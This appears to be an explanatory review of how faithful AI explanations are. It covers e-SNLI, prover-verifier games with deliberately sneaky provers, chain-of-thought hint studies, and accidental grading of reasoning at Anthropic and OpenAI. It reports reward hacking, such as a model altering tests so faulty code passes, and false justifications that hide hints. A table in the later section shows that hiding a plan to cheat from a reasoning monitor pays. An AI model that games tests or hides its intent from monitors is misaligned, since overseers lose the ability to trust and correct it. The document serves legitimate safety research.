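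People normally explain an answer to someone who knows the question, so it is unusual to ask them for an explanation that is sufficient on its own. Camburu gives an example of one that isn't. "A woman is a person" correctly explains both why "A woman is in the park" entails "A person is in the park" and why it contradicts "There is no person in the park". Explain then predict needs explanations full enough to determine the answer by themselves, and most datasets don't contain them.

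### What imitation can teach

e-SNLI supplies labels for the explanation, which most explaining systems lack. But the workers saw each pair together with its correct label and wrote why that label was right, so, like other human reasons, their sentences train a model for plausibility and not for faithfulness.

The gap matters because models can use shortcuts in SNLI. Camburu cites earlier work in which a model that saw only the hypothesis labeled 67% of pairs correctly, about twice the rate of guessing. Words such as "nobody" and "sleeping" appear mostly in contradictions, because workers used them when they had to write something false.

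Camburu tested whether a network that reads only the hypothesis, a shortcut that often gives the right label, could also write a good explanation. She trained one network to predict the label from the hypothesis alone and another to write the explanation from the same input. On the first 100 test pairs, 66 labels were correct, but the explanations scored only 6.83 out of 100. This is a strong argument for training on written explanations, since a model that writes correct ones has probably learned more than the shortcut.

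The model may not use what it has learned, though. A predict-then-explain model could label "The man is sleeping" a contradiction because of the word "sleeping", and then write that nobody can inspect a uniform while asleep. The label and the reason are both correct, and both losses are low, but the explanation doesn't describe how the model chose the label.

*ICE* (2026) examined scores for how much each word of an e-SNLI pair influenced three language models. The scores' faithfulness was unrelated to how well they matched the words people had highlighted, with correlations below 0.04, where 1 is a perfect correlation. This might not hold for explanations written as sentences. For those, Sun compared ordinary fine-tuning on e-SNLI with a method that also uses highlighted words or links between words. Across five training runs, ordinary fine-tuning produced significantly more unfaithful explanations,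 so imitating people's explanations had left room for improvement.

### Two tests of the link

Even if training doesn't link the explanation to the answer, the two might still become linked because one network produces both. Wiegreffe and colleagues looked for such a link in their joint T5 model in two ways.

They first added random noise to the input to see whether answers and explanations got worse together. For the hamburger question, the model still wrote "have fun" with a sensible reason at a noise level of 15. At 20 it gave no valid answer, and its explanation was "a hamburger is a hamburger". Across the first version of CoS-E, accuracy fell most steeply between those two levels, and explanation quality was lowest at 20. Answers and explanations also got worse together on e-SNLI.

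The other test masked the words that mattered most for the label and retrained the model. This damaged the explanations more than masking random words did. Masking the words that mattered most for the explanation likewise made the labels worse.

Wiegreffe and colleagues describe these as conditions that a faithful model must meet, but an unfaithful model may meet them too. In the example of the sleeping man, a model might use "sleeping" as a shortcut to the label and as part of an argument in the explanation, so masking the word would damage both. Heavy noise would also ruin two unrelated computations if they shared an input.

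### Contradictory explanations

Contradictions between a model's explanations also show that something is wrong, and finding them requires no access to the model's internals. Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019), in *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations*, searched for such contradictions in the 2018 explain-then-predict model with attention.

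For each explanation the model gave on the test set, a program generated contradicting statements by deleting a "not" or by putting the explanation's key terms into phrasing typical of another label. For example, "One cannot eat and sleep simultaneously" became "Eat implies sleep". The researchers trained a second network to work backward from a premise and an explanation to a hypothesis. It took the original premise and one of the contradicting statements and produced a hypothesis that might lead the model to write that statement. They then ran the model on the premise and the new hypothesis, and counted a success only if its explanation matched one of the contradicting statements word for word.

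One premise described a guy in a red jacket snowboarding in midair. For the hypothesis "A guy is outside in the snow", the model predicted entailment and generated the explanation "Snowboarding is done outside." For "The guy is outside", it predicted contradiction, with the explanation "Snowboarding is not done outside."

The search found 1,044 contradictory pairs of explanations, of which 540 were distinct. The researchers checked 100 by hand and judged 82% of the new hypotheses realistic, which suggests about 443 genuine cases, or 4.5% of the 9,824 test pairs. The search did not count contradictions phrased in other words, so a more flexible one would probably find more. But contradictions are not common in ordinary use. The researchers read the first 50 test explanations, plus 20 about women and 16 about snowboarding, and found none.

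A contradiction shows that the model either misreported a decision or made a bad one, but not which, as Camburu and colleagues stress. The model they tested predicts the label from the explanation alone, so the false claim about snowboarding probably did cause the wrong answer. In a predict-then-explain model, the same sentence might have had no connection with the label. A lack of contradictions also doesn't show that the explanations are accurate, since a model can give the same false account of its decisions every time.

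### After large language models

These accuracy figures are out of date, and the main practical reason for collecting e-SNLI no longer applies. In 2018 a network needed hundreds of thousands of human-written examples to learn to write a readable explanation. A current language model can write one on request because it was trained on vast amounts of text and to follow instructions, and it often writes a chain of thought before it answers. Cheah and colleagues use e-SNLI's sentence pairs as questions for models with 8 billion weights, and take the explanations from the models themselves.

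There is still no label for whether an explanation matches how the model reached its answer. A language model learned what a reason looks like from text that people wrote, so its fluency is again only evidence that its explanations are plausible. Cheah and colleagues make the same complaint about some newer training methods that replace human explanations with a judge. One of these, MARIO, rewards a model when a separate judge can predict the correct answer from its explanation. They argue that this favours persuasive justifications and may discourage a model from mentioning a bias that did affect its answer.

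## Prover-verifier games: maths solutions written to be checked

A model rewarded for convincing a judge may learn to write persuasive explanations for wrong answers. In an experiment on grade-school word problems, researchers at OpenAI tried to prevent this by training the judge on wrong solutions that another model had written to fool it (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024, *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*).

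The team wanted legible solutions, ones that a person or a weaker model can easily follow and check. It had no labels for legibility, so it used a much smaller language model in place of a human reader. The approach relies on solutions being easier to check than to find. For example, a model that can't solve a problem may still notice that a solution multiplies 5 by 9 and gets 36.

### What training for correct answers did to the writing

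The team first trained a large model from the GPT-4 family by rewarding correct answers. Accuracy rose, but the solutions grew longer as the model began to solve each problem in several ways. Later in training they became largely unintelligible, even when the answers were right. The reward depended only on the final number, so nothing kept the rest of the solution readable.

Human contractors then had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct. They could do this reliably for solutions from the starting model, which had already been lightly trained on maths texts, including human-written proofs. They were slower and less accurate with solutions from the trained model, especially on problems it could not reliably solve. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), they made nearly twice as many errors on the highly optimised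 solutions.

### Completeness and soundness

The game has a prover, which writes solutions, and a verifier, which scores them. The prover plays a helpful role on some problems and a sneaky role on others. The goal comes from the theory of interactive proofs, a branch of computer science that studies how a weak checker can test claims from a powerful source it does not trust. A prover's solutions are checkable if two conditions hold:

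- **Completeness:** for every problem, the helpful prover writes a correct solution and the verifier accepts it.
- **Soundness:** the verifier rejects every incorrect solution that any prover from the same family of models could write.

Neither condition is much use alone, because a verifier could accept every correct solution by accepting everything, and could avoid accepting incorrect ones by rejecting everything.

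Kirchner and colleagues prove that the two conditions hold exactly when the game is at an equilibrium in which the verifier commits to its strategy first, the provers respond as well as they can, and no player gains by changing strategy. The proof assumes that a prover can produce any possible solution, which real networks can't do, and nobody can test a verifier against every wrong solution. The experiment therefore aimed for a helpful prover whose solutions are usually correct and accepted, and a verifier that withstands a limited set of attacks.

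### A round of training

The problems came from GSM, a set of grade-school maths questions with known answers, plus about 100,000 similar ones that ChatGPT generated. The team gave half to the verifier and half to the prover, so the two never trained on the same problem. In the main experiment, the prover's original training had used about 1,000 times as much computation as the verifier's.

Each round starts with the verifier. It scores pairs of solutions to the same problem, one correct and one incorrect, and its loss depends on the gap between the scores:

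loss = log(1 + e^(score of incorrect solution − score of correct solution))

The loss is 0.13 if the correct solution scores two points higher than the incorrect one, and 2.13 if it scores two points lower. In the first round, all the solutions come from the starting prover, and the incorrect ones are its ordinary mistakes.

The prover trains next, by reinforcement learning. One network plays both roles, and its instructions tell it which one to play. The sneaky instructions ask for a subtle flaw that changes the answer, supposedly as a study aid, and forbid the prover to point it out. For each problem the program samples a batch of solutions and subtracts the batch's average verifier score from each score. If s is the result, the reward is:

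- s, if s is above zero and the solution suits the role (correct for helpful, incorrect for sneaky)
- −s, if s is above zero and the solution does not suit the role
- −1, if s is zero or below

Suppose the verifier gives four solutions scores of 3, 2, 0 and −1, which average 1.

| Solution | Verifier's score | s | Reward in helpful role | Reward in sneaky role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | 3 | 2 | −2 | 2 |
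| Correct | 2 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Correct | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Incorrect | −1 | −2 | −1 | −1 |

The round ends when the sneaky prover's incorrect solutions score as high as the helpful prover's correct ones. The team then adds solutions from both roles to the verifier's training data and restarts both models from their original weights. The next verifier therefore trains on the tricks that fooled the previous one, so the next sneaky prover has to find new ones.

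In an example from OpenAI, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. A sneaky solution from round 1 claims that 5 × 9 = 36. One from round 3 has no arithmetic errors, but it multiplies Aliya's age by five instead of three, which makes Shawna 15 and her father 75. Another late-round solution divides 1,150 square feet of wall by 400 square feet per gallon of paint and gets 3.25 instead of 2.875, so the characters buy four gallons when they need only three. When Kirchner and colleagues had GPT-4 rate small portions of sneaky solutions, the worst portion stayed very poor from round to round while the average improved, so the flaw was still there but less of the text around it was wrong.

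### Choosing the verifier and the reward

The verifier has to be weaker than the prover, but not by too much. Training went similarly when the verifier had between about 1/1,000 and 1/60 of the prover's computation, but became unstable at 1/10,000. When the verifier was as large as the prover, it did not become harder to fool over the rounds, and the prover's solutions were accurate but hard to follow. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a tiny verifier can't check anything, while a prover can easily anticipate the mistakes of a verifier its own size. However, they could not rule out badly chosen training settings as the cause.

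The reward in the table also differs from the theory, which requires any solution that suits the prover's role to earn more than any that does not. With this reward, the helpful prover loses 0.2 for an incorrect solution with s = 0.2 but loses 1 for a correct solution with a below-average score.

The team tried a reward that fits the theory, but it trained worse. This reward gave solutions that suited the prover's role the verifier's score, and all others a fixed −2. The two roles soon developed different writing styles, which a very small classifier could tell apart throughout training. A verifier can then do well by recognising the style instead of checking the maths. With the reward in the table, the same kind of classifier separated the roles almost perfectly at the end of the first round, but did little better than chance in the last. The researchers think this is why the verifier kept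 improving.

### How well people could check the solutions

To test the verifiers, the team trained new provers that played only the sneaky role. These provers generally needed more training to fool verifiers from later rounds. When the verifier had 1/100 of the prover's computation, no attack beat the versions from after the initial round within the limit of 8,000 training steps. But the team tried only three kinds of attack, and soundness covers every possible attack.

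For the human test, 75 people made 15,983 judgements, again with 45 seconds per solution. They judged solutions from the starting model, the correctness-only model at two stages of training, and each round's helpful prover. They did not find out whether their judgements were right. The team left out four people who did no better than chance.

The judges became faster and more accurate as the rounds went on. By the end, the helpful prover solved many more problems than the starting model, and the judges could check its solutions as well as the starting model's, but no better.

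In each round, the team dropped the problems that a prover always got right or always got wrong, about a third of the total, so the test provides little evidence about the easiest and hardest questions. The evidence on sneaky solutions is weaker. It comes from a pilot with ten people, whose accuracy fell over the rounds. But they judged the rounds in order over a month, so practice or tiredness may have affected the results. The pilot also included a version of the game with no roles, in which the prover earned only the verifier's score. People's accuracy at checking that prover's solutions did not change significantly.

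### The legibility tax

The helpful prover was less accurate than the model trained only for correct answers, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. They refer to *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022), a post by co-author Jan Leike, which defines a performance tax as the drop in performance that alignment causes compared with an unaligned baseline.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put accuracy at 60% for the game and 80% for correctness-only training, which would mean the game led to twice as many wrong answers. Kirchner and colleagues plot these accuracies but don't give the numbers. OpenAI says the game achieved half the improvement that came from optimising for correctness alone, which matches Kim and Lee's figures if the starting model solved about 40% of the problems.

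The size of the legibility tax also depends on when training stops. Kirchner and colleagues could have stopped training the correctness-only model earlier, when it was less accurate and more legible, but they knew of no principled way to choose when to stop.

Part of the legibility tax probably arises because a language model works out its answer as it writes, so the same text is both the working and the proof. The working may need false starts, repeated attempts and shorthand, any of which could lower the verifier's score. The model trained only for correctness solved each problem in several ways before answering, which may have helped it but gave readers far too much to check in 45 seconds.

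The reward adds to the problem because, in the table, the correct solution with a score of 0 earns the helpful prover the same −1 as an incorrect solution with a score of −1. A method that reliably reaches the right answer by an awkward route can therefore earn less than a tidier method that fails more often. The network also has to practise writing incorrect solutions in its sneaky role. The helpful prover's accuracy fell towards the end of each round, and Kirchner and colleagues think the shared weights may be the reason.

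"Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs" says it may overestimate how much accuracy is lost by training a model to write solutions people can check. It proposes training one model for accuracy and a second to turn the first model's working into a justification that people can check.

### Solving first and translating afterwards

Kim and Lee, at the South Korean university KAIST, tested this proposal in February 2026. They trained a solver, Llama-2-7b-chat, with a reward of 1 for each correct answer, then froze its weights. A second model of the same type, the translator, takes the problem and the solver's solution and rewrites the solution for a verifier with 1.5 billion weights. As with the separately trained selectors for beer reviews, no single training run has to serve both goals.

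The game now takes place between the translator and the verifier. In its faithful role, the translator must keep the solver's answer. In its sneaky role, it must reach a wrong answer, and it receives the correct answer so that it can avoid it. Kim and Lee also change the definition of completeness to cover only problems that the prover gets right. Under OpenAI's definition, a prover that fails one problem can't be complete, even if its solutions to all the others are easy to check.

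A translation gets a reward of −2 if it changes the solver's answer or if the verifier gives it a below-average score. Otherwise, its reward is the verifier's score if the solver was right, and minus that score if the solver was wrong. The translator is therefore not rewarded for arguing persuasively for the solver's mistakes, but it isn't rewarded for correcting them either, since changing the answer still gets −2.

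Kim and Lee measured accuracy on 1,024 test problems:

| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Base model | 9.6% |
| Trained solver | 57.0% |
| Ordinary game, one prover | 22.3% |
| Separated game, solver and translator | 56.9% |

The separated game lost almost no accuracy, but its design nearly guaranteed this. The translator's instructions include the solver's final answer and tell it to end with that answer, which it did 99.8% of the time. The table shows that a translator can pass on an answer unchanged, but Kim and Lee ran no human study to test whether the translation makes the answer easier to check. They judged legibility from sample outputs, which generally became shorter and more structured over eight rounds.

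One of Kim and Lee's samples suggests that shorter solutions are not always easier to check. A library lends 42 books one day and three times as many the next, and the question asks for the total. The solver calculates 3 × 42 = 126, adds 42 and answers 168. The faithful translation from round 8 states that the library lent 42 books on the first day and 126 on the second, then answers 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translation from the same round has the same two steps but answers 126. To know which is right, a reader has to do the addition that the solver's own text had included. This is a single example, but Kim and Lee chose it to show the improvement.

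The ordinary game also did worse in Kim and Lee's experiment than in OpenAI's original, achieving only about a quarter of the solver's improvement over the base model, compared with half. Kim and Lee used much smaller models and a different reinforcement learning method. They also gave the sneaky prover the correct answer and changed how the program scales the verifier's scores, because training was otherwise too slow. They stopped the ordinary game at round 4, when the sneaky prover could no longer match the helpful prover's scores.

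Kim and Lee suggest that the tax might also arise because the single prover had no chance to reason before it wrote its proof. A prover with a private scratchpad might solve the problem untidily and then write a clean solution, without a second model. They leave this test for future work, so their 35-point gap can't be attributed to separation alone.

### Checkable without being faithful

Kim and Lee call a translation "faithful" if it ends with the solver's answer, even if it doesn't describe how the solver got there. They instruct the translator to use the solver's reasoning, but the reward depends only on the final answer and the verifier's score.

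Suppose the solver had learned to multiply the two numbers in a question and add the first one whenever the word "total" appears. It would answer the library question correctly, and a translator could write a sound derivation of the answer. A reader who checked the derivation would be right to accept 168 but would not learn that the solver's rule fails on other questions.

Kirchner and colleagues accept this limit. They distinguish explainability, an account of the model's reasoning, right or wrong, from legibility, which lets someone verify a solution however the model found it. They argue that correctness matters more than understanding when the stakes are high. This is reasonable for a maths problem, where a valid proof settles the question regardless of who wrote it. A loan decision has no such proof, so checking a well-argued refusal would not reveal that the model had relied on the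 applicant's postcode.

The method also needs known answers to train the verifier, and reasons that people can put into words. Kirchner and colleagues give the example of recognising a face, which people find easy but can't justify in words.

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026), a later theoretical paper, treats checking as a goal in its own right. It uses the term "verifiability without transparency" for cases where a user accepts or rejects a claim by testing its details, without access to the model's internal state. In the paper's example, a language model claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organiser picks one of the schedule's requirements at random and checks it against fixed records. If the schedule breaks at least one of 50 requirements, each check has at least a 1 in 50 chance of exposing the problem, however clever the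 model's arguments are. A trained verifier has no such guarantee, since a new sneaky prover may find a weakness that earlier ones missed.

Adding checks makes a false claim less likely to pass, but because people make mistakes, it can also make a true claim more likely to be rejected. If the model answers every question adequately and a person carries out each check correctly 98% of the time, a sound schedule is guaranteed only an 82% chance of passing ten checks. Zhang and colleagues tested their approach only in simulations between language models. In some pairs of models, but not others, the answers that the verifying model accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest.

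### Legibility in newer reasoning models

Most reasoning models learn from rewards for correct answers, as OpenAI's correctness-only model did, so their working might also be hard for weaker models to use. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito tested this in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026), using 84,396 chains of thought from 12 open models. They gave two small language models progressively longer opening portions of a chain of thought and recorded how often the small models could finish the problem correctly.

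OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12 models but ranked 11th for how much its working helped the small models. The next three in accuracy ranked 9th, 1st and 3rd for helpfulness, so some highly accurate models also wrote helpful working. Across all 12, accuracy and helpfulness had a weak negative rank correlation (−0.39). Longer chains of thought tended to help more.

On competition maths, working that helped small models finish a problem was also easier for them to check. When they flagged an error, they were more often right if the working came from a model with a high helpfulness score. On graduate-level science questions, this link disappeared after the researchers controlled for the working's length, probably because the small models lacked the facts they needed to check it. No people took part, and the study does not show that making working more helpful would make it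 easier to check.

Roytburg and colleagues also examined three reward models, which score outputs during training. Among problems that every model had solved, the reward scores had almost no relation to helpfulness. They suggest adding legibility to the training reward. In 2024, Kirchner and colleagues had warned that optimising a chain of thought in this way may limit a model's performance and encourage it to hide its intentions. They preferred to leave the chain of thought alone and train a separate translator.

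## Reasoning models: what happens when the written reasoning is graded

On e-SNLI, writing a reason before the label lowered accuracy by about two points, and the models needed half a million human explanations to learn how. Large language models did better on both counts. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues at Google put a handful of worked problems, with the steps written out, into a language model's prompt. Without any retraining, the model then wrote out steps for new problems too, and solved more of them than when the examples gave only answers.

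Writing out steps helps because a transformer does a fixed amount of computation for each token. To answer the library question (42 books one day and three times as many the next) directly, the model would have to multiply and add in a single pass through its layers. If it first writes "3 × 42 = 126", it can read the 126 back as input and only has to add. A longer chain of thought gives the model more computation, whereas a short rule or a list of concepts restricts what it can compute.

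Most of the gain from written reasoning depends on what the steps contain. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested this by replacing the reasoning with filler such as "1 2 3". In a 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic says recent Claude models still benefit a little from the filler, because each extra token allows another pass through the network. But with filler alone, they can do almost none of the work in which each step needs the result of the one before. Mythos Preview can handle much longer maths problems with ordinary reasoning than without it.

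### A tool that people happen to be able to read

Reasoning models write far longer chains of thought because developers train them to, mostly by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The reward depends only on the final answer, so if a model writes a wrong line on the library question, corrects it and ends with 168, training makes the wrong line more likely too. The text helps the model reach the answer, and it works as an explanation only because the model first learned to write from human text.

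Leaving the reasoning unsupervised can make a model's plans to cheat easier to detect. Developers reward polite and harmless answers, so a model learns not to announce such plans in its answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) points out that the reasoning may still contain them. It proposes automated monitors that read the reasoning and flag suspicious cases for a developer to block or review. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives the example of a model that writes down its intention to cheat, which is easier to monitor than one that leaves it out.

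Cheating of this kind, called reward hacking, is common in reinforcement learning. For example, a coding model might change a test so that its faulty program passes. *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 paper by Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, reports that the hacks became more complex and harder to detect as the company scaled up this training. The only general remedy at the time was for people to monitor the models, and the researchers did not expect that to keep working as the models' actions grew more complicated.

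Anthropic has little confidence that any leading model's written reasoning gives a complete and accurate picture of how the model reasons. But if a model does not write legibly about a topic, Anthropic expects that it is not doing sophisticated step-by-step reasoning about that topic, since all the steps would have to fit into a single pass through the model.

That argument fails if the model hides information in its wording, as the selector for beer reviews could using punctuation. Anthropic tested for this by replacing Mythos Preview's reasoning with a paraphrase, which would destroy most such codes. The model solved maths problems just as well, so it was probably using the ordinary meaning of the words, at least in maths. But something can still influence the answer without appearing in the reasoning if it needs no intermediate steps.

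### Hints that go unmentioned

In April 2025 Anthropic published a counterfactual test of two reasoning models. The researchers gave the models test questions with hints about the answer, looked for cases where a hint had changed a model's answer, and checked whether the chain of thought mentioned the hint. According to the Brazilian magazine Exame (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

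The percentages cover only the questions where the hint changed the model's answer. If hints changed a model's answer on 200 questions out of 1,000, a rate of 25% means the reasoning mentioned the hint on 50 of those 200. On the other 150, the reasoning would argue for the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

In another experiment, the researchers rewarded the models for choosing wrong answers that followed the hints. The models often wrote false justifications for these answers instead of mentioning the hints. The reward depended on the answer, so a false justification did not reduce it.

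These results do not contradict Anthropic's limited claim about step-by-step reasoning. Copying an answer from a hint takes almost no computation, so the model can do it without writing anything down. The same is true of many influences people most want an explanation to reveal, such as an applicant's postcode or a user's stated opinion.

### Influence without mention

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the test treats an incomplete explanation as a false one. Suppose a hint favours option B, and the model gives the evidence for B but not for A. If the model chooses B because of that argument, the argument helped produce the answer even though it never mentions the hint.

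The researchers gave three small language models multiple-choice questions with three kinds of hint. One was a sentence saying a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. Another put the suggested answer in XML, a format for labelling data. In the third, black squares marked the correct options in some example questions and the suggested option in the real one. By the usual test, at least 80% of the explanations were unfaithful under every condition, rising to nearly all with the XML and black-square hints.

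Zaman and Srivastava then applied other tests to these supposedly unfaithful explanations. The simplest replaced the whole chain of thought with three dots, which changed more than 20% of the answers in many conditions and 60% in one. Another test altered a model's weights to make it forget one reasoning step at a time, then checked whether its answer changed. For one of the three models, Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the explanations that could be tested contained a step that changed the answer when forgotten. The two tests ranked the models differently, and Zaman and Srivastava conclude that no single test captures faithfulness.

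Their main evidence comes from splitting a hint's effect into a part that acts directly and a part that acts through the written reasoning. P is the probability that the model gives the hinted answer:

direct effect = P(hint in prompt, original reasoning) − P(no hint, original reasoning)

indirect effect = P(no hint, reasoning written after the hint) − P(no hint, original reasoning)

Suppose a model gives the hinted answer with probability 0.10 when it has neither the hint nor the reasoning it wrote after seeing the hint. Adding only the hint raises the probability to 0.40, a direct effect of 0.30. Adding only that reasoning raises it from 0.10 to 0.50, an indirect effect of 0.40. The prompt doesn't contain the hint in the second case, so the reasoning must have carried some of the hint's influence.

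The professor hint had an indirect effect clearly different from zero for all three models on all three question sets, although the explanations never mentioned the hint.

| Hint | Main route to the hinted answer | Chance that at least one of 16 explanations mentions the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Professor's opinion | Varies by model and task | Almost 90% for one model, under 50% for the others |
| Answer in XML | Direct | Little higher than for one explanation |
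| Black squares | Through the reasoning | Little higher than for one explanation |

Zaman and Srivastava see the last column as further evidence of incompleteness, since a model that mentions the professor in some attempts evidently can report the hint. This argument is weaker, because a model that mentioned the hint at random in 13% of attempts would also have an 89% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16. Zaman and Srivastava consider whether they are only selecting lucky runs, and reply that random mentions would have risen similarly for every hint. But a very low rate of mentions would also produce a nearly flat line. Users also normally get one explanation, so a mention in one of 16 attempts may not reach them.

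The language model used to detect mentions of the hint was also unreliable. It missed about two-thirds of the real mentions, and about two-thirds of the mentions it reported were mistaken. The researchers therefore repeated the three-dots and forgetting tests on explanations that contained none of the hint's words, and the findings held.

The pattern was less uniform in larger models. The share of explanations that didn't mention the hint stayed high, though it fell to 65% in one condition. For Qwen-3-32B, a reasoning model, the reasoning written after an XML hint made the hinted answer less likely.

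Zaman and Srivastava show that written reasoning can influence the answer even when it omits something important, though they do not claim that all chains of thought are faithful. Such reasoning is little help to someone who needs the missing fact. If a postcode led a model to emphasise an applicant's missed payments, the missed payments may have produced the refusal, but the applicant would still not find out about the postcode.

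### Why not grade the reasoning?

The obvious remedy is to reward good reasoning as well as good answers. Without such a reward, the text may become hard to read, as it did in OpenAI's model trained only for correct maths answers. DeepSeek had a similar problem with an early version of R1, which mixed languages in its reasoning. In its 2025 paper on R1, DeepSeek reports that adding a reward for keeping to one language made the reasoning more readable but slightly lowered performance.

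DeepSeek's reward concerned only the form of the text. Rewarding its content is riskier, because the model may learn what to write without changing what it does. Baker and colleagues tested this while training models to write code. They had a second language model check the reasoning for signs of reward hacking and made its verdict part of the reward.

For example, suppose that passing the tests earns 1 point and that the monitor subtracts 1 if it finds a plan to cheat.

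| What the model does | Tests | Monitor | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves the task | Pass | No flag | 1 |
| Tries honestly and fails | Fail | No flag | 0 |
| Cheats and writes down the plan | Pass | Flag | 0 |
| Cheats without writing down the plan | Pass | No flag | 1 |

Hidden cheating scores as well as honest work on tasks the model can solve, and it is the only way to score on tasks the model cannot solve. Training therefore favours leaving the plan to cheat out of the written reasoning, and the monitor stops detecting the cases it was meant to catch.

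OpenAI concluded that directly optimising the chain of thought may improve performance in the short run, but does not eliminate all misbehaviour and can cause a model to hide its intent (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *The Most Forbidden Technique*). It therefore recommended against putting strong pressure on the reasoning of leading models, but hoped that future research would find a safe way to do so. One proposal, in *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026), is to reward reasoning for being informative about the model's output, without using a monitor.

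Ferreira and colleagues' classifiers had likewise changed little besides their top-layer attention. A chain of thought is harder to separate from the computation because the model needs it to solve long problems. But a plan to cheat can be short, and the model may not need to write it down.

### Graders that read the reasoning by accident

To keep graders from seeing a model's reasoning, the training program has to remove the thinking part of the output before a grader scores the answer. This is simple in principle, but a modern training run combines many kinds of task, each with its own reward code. A mistake in the code for any of them can expose the reasoning to a grader, as happened at both Anthropic and OpenAI.

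Anthropic disclosed in its report on Mythos Preview that a technical error had given reward code access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. The error affected only computer use through a graphical interface, office-related tasks and a small set of science and engineering tasks. In some cases the code included preference models, which are trained to score outputs by human preference, so the reasoning received some direct supervision. The same error had affected the training of the earlier models Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

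Anthropic does not know whether the error significantly changed how Mythos Preview reasons. It thinks the model plausibly became somewhat better at reasoning without writing its thoughts down, or at keeping secrets. Anthropic also disclosed that it had selected some training examples from earlier models' transcripts using filters that had access to the reasoning.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, pointed out earlier cases. Its *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* lists Claude Opus 4, whose reasoning was exposed to grading, apparently because Anthropic had not decided whether to avoid this. It also lists a separate error in Opus 4.6 that affected fewer than 0.01% of samples, concentrated near the end of training.

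Redwood argues that checking 100 random samples of what the reward code received would probably have revealed the larger error. If 8% of the samples contained reasoning, the chance of finding none in 100 would be about 1 in 4,000. The smaller error would have escaped such a check at least 99% of the time. Redwood also suggests changing only the reasoning in a recorded attempt to see whether the reward changes. It estimates that a fairly reliable process for catching these errors would have taken one person a couple of weeks.

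In the same post, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning away from training pressure. In spring 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had made the same kind of mistake. OpenAI had scanned earlier runs with a system it built to detect training on the chain of thought, and found that language models acting as graders had been able to read the reasoning during part of the training of several released models. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the trajectories, or complete attempts at a task.

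OpenAI concluded that the effect on monitorability was probably small, and gave Redwood an early draft of its report. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* describes OpenAI's two main lines of evidence:

- Access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores. Graders with and without access agreed about as often as two graders without access whose instructions differed slightly.
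- OpenAI's score for how well a monitor can detect problems from the reasoning stayed fairly constant during the affected training. The company also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on the score. It did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

### How much the evidence rules out

Redwood mostly agreed with OpenAI. It said the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about releasing the affected models. Its remaining concern is that effects too small for OpenAI's tests to detect may still matter in a very large training run.

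Two graders with slightly different instructions might disagree 3% of the time, for example, so the comparison could miss a 1% effect from reading the reasoning. Redwood supposes the whole run might have been ten trillion tokens. If 1.5% of them went through the affected grader and the reasoning changed 1% of its scores, the reasoning would still have affected the scores for 1.5 billion tokens. Redwood suspects this could exceed the amount used in most published research on how quickly such training makes reasoning less informative. OpenAI has not released the real size of the run, which is commercially sensitive.

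The monitorability score could also miss a narrow effect. Redwood imagines a model that mentions a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected attempts and gets a lower score each time. This would involve only 15 attempts in a million (Redwood's review gives ten times that because of an arithmetic error). The model might learn to stop mentioning the wish without its reasoning changing in any other way. Redwood puts the chance that training suppressed signs of this kind at about 3%. It expects that the reasoning would still reveal most attempts to do something harmful, but developers would have lost early evidence that the model had bad goals.

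OpenAI also ran experiments in which it deliberately graded reasoning. All but one graded the reasoning in more samples than had been affected in any released model, and the researchers found no change in the properties they measured. Redwood found this persuasive for those properties, such as how confident the reasoning sounds, but thinks rare admissions of bad goals might respond differently to grading.

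Redwood's review was an outside check on OpenAI's report, but the reviewers could not test every claim themselves. After reading their comments, OpenAI added some missing information but still asked readers to accept some points without published evidence. Redwood says the report would not convince someone who assumed OpenAI was choosing its evidence selectively.

Hiding a model's reasoning from graders may not fully protect it either because, as Redwood notes, rewards for the final answer can also change how the model reasons. Ryan Greenblatt, a Redwood researcher, suspects that this explains more than the accidents do. He guesses that Claude models write down significantly less of their reasoning than OpenAI's models, largely because they don't distinguish strongly between thinking and answer. Later models can also pick up the habits of earlier ones by training on their transcripts. Redwood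 therefore thinks it would be a mistake to focus only on whether graders can see the reasoning.

### A separate summary for the user

Even so, the main rule for developers is to hide the reasoning from graders. OpenAI's guidelines for reinforcement learning, published in September 2026, say that automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Anthropic says it does not generally train models in ways that would directly encourage their reasoning to look any particular way. These rules do not guarantee that the reasoning will stay informative, and OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicts that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor by reading their reasoning.

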